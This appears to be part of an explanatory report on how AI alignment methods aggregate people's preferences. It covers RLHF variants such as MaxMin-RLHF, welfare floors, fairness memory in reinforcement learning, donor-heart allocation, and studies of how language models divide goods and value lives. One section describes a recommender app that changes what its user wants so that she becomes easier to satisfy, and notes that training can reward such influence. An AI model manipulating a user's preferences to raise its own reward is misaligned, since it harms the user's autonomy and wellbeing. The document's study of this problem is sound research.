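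Their remedy, the sign estimator, looks for scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, instead of scores that match the probabilities. The result depends on which answer the majority prefers in each pair, but not on the size of the majority. The sign estimator recovers the ranking by average utility if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. They are in the example with three answers, where half the raters value *x* at 6 above its average and half at 6 below, so the sign estimator correctly puts *x* first. In a test with simulated users modelled on real people, disagreement with the population's true average preferences fell from 12 per cent under standard RLHF to 8 per cent.

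The condition fails in the example with a 70 per cent majority, where most people are 1.8 units above the average and the rest are 4.2 below it. The sign estimator therefore chooses *x*, as RLHF does. It corrects a statistical bias but does not protect a small group with much more at stake than everyone else, the case in which counting votes and adding up welfare differ most.

### Training for the group that does worst

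*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward model must fit a group of raters badly if the group's preferences are distinctive enough, and that the problem gets worse as the group's share of the raters shrinks. To protect such groups, the paper proposes applying maximin to groups of raters. Its method sorts raters into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then refitting each model to the people assigned to it. At each step of training, the method finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

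They tested this on Tulu2-7B, a small language model, with GPT-4 simulating raters from two groups. When one group was ten times as large as the other, a single reward model predicted 71.6 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. On one dataset, the language model trained with that reward model beat the original 55 per cent of the time by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 57.5 and 60 per cent. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 also judged the results. Neither group did worse under MaxMin-RLHF, so the test provides little evidence about how large the losses from maximin are when one group can gain only if another loses.

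Our first example does involve such a conflict. Suppose each group gets zero from the answer it likes less. If the model gives answer *y* with probability *q*, the majority's expected utility is 1 − *q* and the minority's is 5*q*. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, which happens when *q* is one-sixth. Maximin would therefore give the minority its preferred answer only one time in six, because the minority gains five times as much from that answer as the majority gains from the other. The average utility would be about 0.83, compared with 1.5 if the model always answered *y*. Maximin would choose the same probability even if the minority were 1 per cent of the raters.

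Maximin also depends on where each group's utility scale starts. Comparisons between answers reveal only differences in utility, so adding 10 to all of the minority's scores would fit the data equally well. The minority would then seem far better off than the majority whatever the model did, and maximin would always choose *x*. Preference data provide no common zero for comparing people's levels of utility, so designers have to choose one. MaxMin-RLHF also matches Rawls's principle only loosely, because his principle concerns primary goods, whereas MaxMin-RLHF identifies the group least satisfied with a chatbot's answers. It also protects groups rather than individuals, so it can overlook a person whose preferences are unusual within their own group.

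Later work treats MaxMin-RLHF mainly as one option among several. *MPO* (2025) relates it to methods that maximize a weighted sum of several reward models, and finds that both approaches have notable practical limitations.

### Tracing a model's impact on each person

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) offer a way to compare many such rules. They assume that each person's utility is linear, meaning a weighted sum of an option's features. When raters choose who should receive a kidney, for example, the features might be the years of life gained and the years spent waiting, and each rater weights them differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues appeal to Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding people's utilities.

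They then summarize everything a model does in a single list of numbers, its impact vector. For each choice that the model will face, we take the difference in features between the first option and the second, and multiply it by how far the model's chance of choosing the first option is above or below one-half. Averaging over all the choices gives the vector:

impact = average of [feature difference × (chance of choosing the first option − ½)]

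A person's welfare from the model is the sum of the model's impacts on each feature, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. A model that chose at random would give everyone zero welfare. Suppose a model's impact is +0.5 on years of life gained and −0.2 on years spent waiting. Ann, whose weights are 4 and 1, gets 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Bob, whose weights are 1 and 5, gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so by his weights the model is worse than choosing at random.

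Welfare is a complicated function of a model's internal settings but a simple function of its impact. The set of achievable impacts is also convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable impacts is achievable too, at least to a close approximation. Finding the model with the highest average welfare is therefore a standard linear optimization problem, and designers can add further requirements without making it much harder.

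The vector also shows that, if the same mix of questions comes up in training and in use, a model trained with pooled RLHF has the same average effect on everyone as drawing a rater at random for each question and copying that rater's choice. In our first example, the model answers *x* 51.4 per cent of the time. This result applies to a model that follows the fitted probabilities. If the last step of training pushes harder towards high scores, the model will choose *x* more often than a randomly drawn rater would.

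If raters always chose the answer they preferred, the share for *x* would be 70 per cent. This is the same as drawing one person at random and using their preferred answer, a rule economists call a random dictatorship. It is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because a person's report matters only when they are drawn, and then an honest report gets them the answer they prefer. In ordinary RLHF, raters can gain by exaggerating. If everyone in the majority pretended to be certain that *x* was better, they could raise its share from 51.4 to about 70 per cent.

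The table applies these rules to the first example, along with two that set a minimum for everyone's welfare:

| Rule | Chance of *x* | Each person in the majority | Each person in the minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 0% | −0.50 | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| Pooled RLHF | 51.4% | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Random dictatorship | 70% | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.16 |
| Highest average, nobody below −0.2 | 30% | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
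| Highest average, nobody below 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random dictatorship is strategyproof, but here it does worse on average than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its loss can be arbitrarily large when a few people care a great deal about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite.

### Welfare floors as extra weights

The last two rules in the table are what Wojtowicz and colleagues call harm-bounded alignment. Designers choose a welfare floor for each person, then maximize average welfare while keeping everyone at or above their floor. The solution also maximizes a weighted sum of welfare in which some people count for more than usual. Only people who would otherwise fall below their floor can get extra weight, and they get just enough to reach it. With a floor of −0.2, the majority's total weight rises from 0.7 to 1.5, which balances the minority's 0.3 ×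 5.

Designers could set the floor at zero, so that nobody does worse than under random choice, or limit each person's loss to a certain share of the most they could have gained. They could also raise the floor to the highest level that everyone can reach, which turns the rule into maximin. In our example that level is zero, so the model would give each answer half the time. MaxMin-RLHF gave *y* only one time in six because we measured welfare from each group's less preferred answer instead of from random choice. Raising a floor never increases average welfare, and each further increase tends to reduce it by more.

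When people want opposite things on a single question, a floor of zero leaves a coin toss as the only option. A model that answers many kinds of question can instead defer to each person on the questions they care about most.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's weights from four sets of real choices:

| Dataset | Options | Features | Choices the linear model predicted | Average welfare lost by random dictatorship |
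|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | 5 | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Two chatbot answers | 15 | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 7 | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups in a trolley problem | 20 | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The random dictatorship lost more where majorities were narrower. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed on whether a feature counted for or against an option but disagreed on how much it counted. In the other two datasets, they often disagreed on both. The Moral Machine figures are the least reliable, because the model behind them predicts 60 per cent of choices between two options, which is only slightly better than guessing.

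The main results come from Community Alignment, which contains 2,387 raters with enough choices to analyse. The rule that maximized average welfare, pooled RLHF and the random dictatorship each left some of these raters worse off than random choice would have. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. A small number of people accounted for most of this drop. If one of them left the dataset, their floor would no longer apply and everybody else could do better. Floors therefore give designers a reason to leave out people with unusual preferences when they recruit raters. But those people are hard to identify reliably. When Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's effect on the others from two random halves of the data, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39.

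They also tested the assumption of linear utility by adding squared features. This clearly improved predictions only for kidneys, and even there, treating utilities as linear reduced welfare by about 1 per cent. A more serious limitation, they admit, is that the guarantees hold only for the features in the model. If the features omit something people care about, or if training changes how the model represents its answers, a person could fall below their floor without anyone noticing. They don't claim that 15 features are enough to describe what people want from a chatbot. Designers must also know roughly which questions the model will receive. They leave open who should set the floors and weights, which they call a question of governance.

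### The moral theories these rules resemble

The rule with the highest average is utilitarian in form, but it adds up raters' preferences rather than the welfare of the people affected. In the kidney data, raters chose between patients, so a rater's "welfare" is how well an allocation fits their moral views. A patient going without a kidney counts against an allocation only if a rater objects. The same is true of the Moral Machine, whose raters were not the people at risk in its dilemmas. Even a guaranteed minimum for every rater would not protect the patients. Community Alignment comes closer to measuring the welfare of those affected, since people who rate chatbot answers may also use chatbots, but the answers they prefer may still not be good for them.

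Pooled RLHF looks more like the view that people with conflicting claims should each have a chance than like utilitarianism. Copying a randomly drawn rater gives every rater the same chance of deciding, much as tossing a coin gave Jack and Jill the same chance of a cure. But Jack and Jill both needed the cure, while many raters have nothing at stake in the answer and are as likely to be drawn as those who do. Any fairness in the lottery also depends on who the developers recruited. If training pushes hard towards high scores, little of the lottery remains, because the model gives the answer that leads in the pooled labels nearly every time.

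Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups preferred maximizing the average above a floor. Their floor was a minimum income, whereas this one limits how much a person can lose compared with random choice. It gives extra weight to a rich person who would lose slightly from a model, but not to a poor person who would gain slightly. The floor is therefore closer to Nagel's idea that nobody should bear a loss for the sake of others' gains than to giving priority to the worse off. A prioritarian would need to know how well each person's life is going, which developers can't learn by asking which of two answers someone prefers.

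## How AI systems allocate benefits among people and over time

Training on human feedback usually treats each answer as a separate choice. Other AI systems make a long series of decisions that affect the same people, such as which clinic gets the next vaccine delivery. Engineers often train these systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions.

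The standard objective is to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

return = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.99, a reward 69 steps from now counts for about half as much as the same reward now. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, give each affected person a separate reward function, and therefore a separate return. If a designer adds everyone's rewards at each step and trains the system on the sum, the objective is the sum of everyone's returns, so it adds across both people and moments. If γ is 1 and the rewards measure welfare, this is what Broome calls complete utilitarianism. Setting γ below 1 gives less weight to later welfare, which Sidgwick rejected.

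### Totals or single rounds

Suppose a program assigns one appointment a week for four weeks. An appointment is always worth 5 to Ann and 4 to Bob, and the program does not discount later benefits.

| Appointments for Ann | Ann's total | Bob's total | Sum | Square roots of the totals | Product of the totals | Square roots taken each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 4.47 | 0 | 8.94 |
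| 3 | 15 | 4 | 19 | 5.87 | 60 | 8.71 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 5.99 | 80 | 8.47 |
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 17 | 5.70 | 60 | 8.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 4.00 | 0 | 8.00 |

Maximizing the sum of rewards gives Ann every appointment, no matter how many weeks the program runs. Discounting doesn't help Bob, because it shrinks both people's rewards by the same proportion in any given week.

Giving priority to the person with the lower accumulated total changes the result. If we add the square roots of the totals, or multiply the totals as Nash welfare does, the best policy gives each person two appointments. But if we take square roots week by week and add them up, Ann gets all four again, because √5 is more than √4. Applying Nash welfare each week gives no guidance, because somebody always gets nothing that week, which makes the product zero.

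Here an engineer has to choose between the lifetime and time-slice views. The weekly square-root rule works better when the program can divide the benefit. If the program could split each appointment, and half an appointment were worth half as much as a whole one, the rule would give Ann five-ninths of the time and Bob four-ninths.

### What a fair system has to remember

To equalize totals, the program needs a record of who has already received what. In the third week, Ann and Bob value the appointment exactly as they did in the first. If one of them had the first two appointments, the other should get the third, but a policy based only on the present situation can't determine who that is.

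Such a policy could toss a coin each week, which gives Ann and Bob equal chances but leaves a one-in-eight chance that one of them gets all four appointments. Using the square roots of the totals, the expected score is about 5.67, which is better than always choosing Ann but worse than the 5.99 for two appointments each. A fixed timetable would also work, as long as nobody missed a week.

Reinforcement learning normally assumes the Markov property, which means that the present state contains everything relevant to the next decision. Alamdari and colleagues point out that fairness often lacks this property, and they restore it by adding a memory, such as a count of past benefits, to the state.

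Alamdari and colleagues also ask when to assess fairness. Suppose two countries will each receive 40,000 vaccines over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months, then 20,000 a month to the second. Another sends 10,000 a month to each. Both plans deliver the same totals, but the second seems fairer because early vaccines prevent illness. They distinguish long-term fairness, which is assessed only at the end, from periodic fairness and anytime fairness, the last of which is assessed using the totals at every step.

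In the appointment example, each week's score is the sum of the square roots of Ann's and Bob's running totals, and we add the scores for all four weeks. Alternating from Ann to Bob scores about 17.6, while giving Ann the first two appointments and Bob the last two scores about 16.6. However, this method counts an early benefit again every later week, so it also favours early benefits regardless of their effect on equality. A designer who wants to keep people level but doesn't otherwise care when they benefit would have to correct for that.

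If the program records only the size of the gap at each moment, it has the same problem as the simultaneous-segments view: it can't distinguish people taking turns being worse off from one person always being worse off. To let inequalities at different times cancel out, it has to track who is worse off at each moment.

Alamdari and colleagues tested their approach in a simulated doughnut shop. The shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps, and a server assigns it to one of five customers. If that customer is away from the counter, the doughnut is wasted. The researchers scored each step by adding one to each customer's doughnut count, taking the logarithms, and summing them. This is a version of Nash welfare that doesn't fall to zero when somebody has nothing.

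The FairQCM method learns from imagined histories as well as real ones. After each decision, it calculates what the score would have been if the customers had started with different numbers of doughnuts. This lets it learn about many histories from one event. It achieved higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods tested.

### Letting old benefits fade

Running totals keep growing, so a system that operates for a long time may have to make decisions with totals unlike any it has seen before. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a memory that fades:

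remembered total = *d* × previous remembered total + latest benefit

If *d* is 0, the system counts only the latest benefit, and if *d* is 1, it weights all benefits so far equally. If *d* is 0.9, a benefit loses half its weight in about 6.6 steps, and the weighted total cannot exceed ten times the largest possible benefit.

Kumar and Yeoh's simulation had ten recipients and two indivisible resources at each step. Two of the recipients consistently got more from a resource than the others, so maximizing the sum would have favoured them indefinitely. They trained systems for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and ran each version ten times. Full memory worked well in episodes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps, it was no better than no memory, while systems with fading memory still learned to distribute resources fairly. A *d* of 0.9 was enough when the goal was Nash welfare,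 but maximin needed about 0.99, because the lowest total changes less often and gives the system less to learn from.

This is good evidence that a common learning method struggles with very large totals, but weaker evidence that fairness over long periods requires forgetting. Kumar and Yeoh compared only full, fading and no memory. They did not test one of the memories that Alamdari and colleagues tried, which stores only how far each person is ahead of the worst-off person. Those numbers can stay small if the system keeps people nearly level.

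They also defend fading on moral grounds, noting that people care less about distant events and forgive old wrongs. In their example, Alice is the only recipient for ten steps before Bob arrives, and a system with full memory may then give Bob everything until he catches up. That seems unfair to Alice, but we could avoid it by starting both counts when Bob arrives. Fading weakens claims that seem legitimate. With *d* at 0.9, a deprivation that ended 20 steps ago has about 12 per cent of its original influence, although on the lifetime view it should still have all of it.

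### When a system can change what its user wants

Even a system with only one user may face conflicting claims if the user's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) represents this by letting the reward function change, partly in response to the system's actions. The same event can then be good by the user's present preferences and bad by their later ones.

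Suppose an app can recommend a book or short videos on each of four evenings. The user now values an evening with a book at 5 and an evening of videos at 2. After one evening of videos, she will value an evening with a book at 1 and an evening of videos at 8.

| Preferences used to judge all four evenings | Books every evening | Videos every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 20 | 8 |
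| Those she has on each evening | 20 | 26 |
| Those she would have after watching videos | 4 | 32 |

A system that adds up satisfaction as it occurs will choose videos, because changing what she wants makes her easier to satisfy. If the system always uses her initial preferences, it will choose books. But this rule would also stop it from helping someone who initially prefers videos discover a love of reading. If a change must be better by both her initial and her later preferences, the system can't recommend either plan over the other.

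*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight ways of defining alignment when people's preferences change and AI systems can influence them. It finds that all eight may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. It also shows that existing training methods can reward AI systems for questionable influence.

A hedonist could avoid choosing between the user's earlier and later preferences by asking which evenings she would enjoy more. Someone who defines welfare as satisfied desire can't avoid that choice, and also has to compare the strength of her desires before and after the change. If we halve the later numbers on the middle row, the videos total 14 instead of 26, and books come first. The usual argument that a later gain makes up for an earlier loss in the same life assumes that we can measure both on one scale, which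 here is almost as hard as comparing two people's welfare.

### Allocating donor hearts

A heart transplant system distributes benefits among people over time, and each heart can go to only one patient. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people what such a system should achieve overall, rather than which of two patients should get a heart. In one comparison, the first option gave 9.7 extra years of life per heart and the second gave 10.4. Survival on the waiting list was also higher under the second option, at 67.4 per cent compared with 53.5, but the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities was lower, at 57.2 per cent compared with 62.6.

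Twenty-six people completed the study, answering about 40 such questions each. From their answers, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to six outcomes, then averaged the weights. They trained a policy on US data from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. The table compares this policy with the current US rules and with a policy that always chooses the patient who would gain the most years.

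| Outcome | Average weight | Current rules | Most years gained | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
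| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Combined score | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

The trained policy achieved about 95 per cent of the score possible with perfect knowledge of the future, compared with 66 per cent for the current rules. Most of that improvement comes from extra years of life, since a policy that only maximizes years already achieves 92 per cent. The trained policy gains about a tenth of a year less per heart than that simpler policy but raises the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities by 5.4 percentage points, which many people would consider worthwhile.

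Zilberstein and colleagues describe averaging the weights as maximizing utilitarian welfare, but as with the kidney data, this is the welfare of the people who answered the questions, not of the patients. The 26 respondents came from academic communities, and 14 had doctorates. Another 22 people started the study but did not finish it. An average can also hide strong disagreement. The mean weight on patients who are hard to match was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few respondents probably cared about this far more than the rest.

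Even the average depends on how we scale each person's weights. Suppose one respondent cares only about years of life, and another cares equally about years of life and survival on the waiting list. If we scale each person's weights to sum to 1, years of life get 75 per cent of the combined weight. If we instead make the squares of each person's weights sum to 1, their share is about 71 per cent. Zilberstein and colleagues note that designers must fix a common scale and could use other rules for combining preferences.

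Whichever average designers use, years gained per heart does not reflect how those years are spread among patients. It also does not reflect how long each patient has already lived, which matters on the lifetime view.

The scoring takes some account of distribution by including transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups, but it is linear, so a fall in a group's rate from 20 to 10 per cent counts the same as a fall from 60 to 50. A prioritarian would probably consider the first fall worse. Each respondent answered ten further questions, and the linear model correctly predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent excluding those of "too close to call". The model is a useful summary of respondents' preferences, but its accuracy doesn't show that they would reject extra priority for the worst-off group.

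### How language models divide goods

Anyone can inspect the formula that Zilberstein and colleagues chose, but researchers have to infer a language model's rule for dividing goods from its answers. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro problems that economists had given to people. The task in each problem was to divide three to six goods, and sometimes money as well, among a few recipients with different tastes. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

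One of their illustrations shows how the principles can conflict. The first recipient values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. The division with the highest total gives them 80 and 40, while the maximin division gives them 45 and 65. Perfect equality, at 35 each, is possible only if nobody gets the second good, which is a case of levelling down because both recipients do worse than under maximin.

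People often chose the division with the smallest gap in welfare, but the models rarely did unless it was also envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's share. When the instructions did not ask for fairness, the models tended to maximize total welfare. But when Hosseini and Khanna offered a list of possible divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the most equal one. So their earlier answers may reflect difficulty finding an equal division as much as a preference for a different one.

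Newer models are not reliably closer to human judgements than older ones. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, with 150 people on the same questions. Each question put the person or model in the place of one of four pirates sharing ten items. Some versions asked whether that pirate's share was acceptable, and others asked whether the pirate would swap it for another pirate's. Each person answered ten questions.

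The models agreed with the matched person 55 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 61 per cent, below the much smaller Phi-4-14B at 67. No model could match everyone, because people given the same question often disagreed. On the easier test of matching the most common human answer, scores ranged from 60 to 82 per cent.

The models were stricter than people about which shares they called fair, and they favoured envy-free divisions more strongly. Some people accepted swaps that would help another pirate at their own expense, but the models almost never did. This is a reason to be cautious about using models to represent people in negotiations. It is weaker evidence of how a model would divide goods between two other people, because the model was always one of the recipients.

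### Exchange rates between lives

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tries to infer how models value lives by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries, and fitting utilities that predict their choices. For each group, it fits a curve on which utility rises with the logarithm of the number saved, then calculates how many lives in one group have the same utility as a given number in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

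A utilitarian who counts everyone equally would expect a ratio of one, unless saving people in one country produced more welfare. Americans live longer on average than Pakistanis, so counting future years of life would tend to push the ratio the other way, towards saving Americans. Someone who gives priority to the worse off might favour the poorer country, but three countries are too few to tell whether the model's choices followed any such principle. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with Kenya, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo ranked highest for saving 60 people.

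These exchange rates also depend heavily on context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choices between 50 outcomes, asking each question both on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed much the same, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treats one life in one country as worth two in another, a change of that size could raise the two to about five, or lower it to about 0.8 and so reverse the preference.

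In a separate test of how the models ranked countries on traits such as culture and democracy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model was the least sensitive, so greater capability doesn't seem to make these preferences more stable.

People mostly use models for particular tasks, so the plain question is a poor guide to what a model will do in use. This is true even if, as a defender of the earlier results could argue, the plain question reveals the model's real values, while a model writing a Reddit post chooses what suits the post. Trhlik and colleagues also found that the plain question produced a distinct pattern of choices, rather than an average of the others.

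It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* compares the quality of models' work when outcomes with high or low fitted utility were at stake, and finds no clear difference. A model might still favour one group when asked to choose between patients, even if it doesn't work harder to benefit that group.

Some apparent inconsistencies in models' answers may come from the questions. In an example from *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a model supports equal access to library resources because it promotes social justice. It also answers that giving more money to the busiest branches could be justified from a utilitarian perspective. These answers are compatible, since someone can describe what utilitarianism implies without accepting it. We would need to see how a model divides the money to learn which principle it follows.
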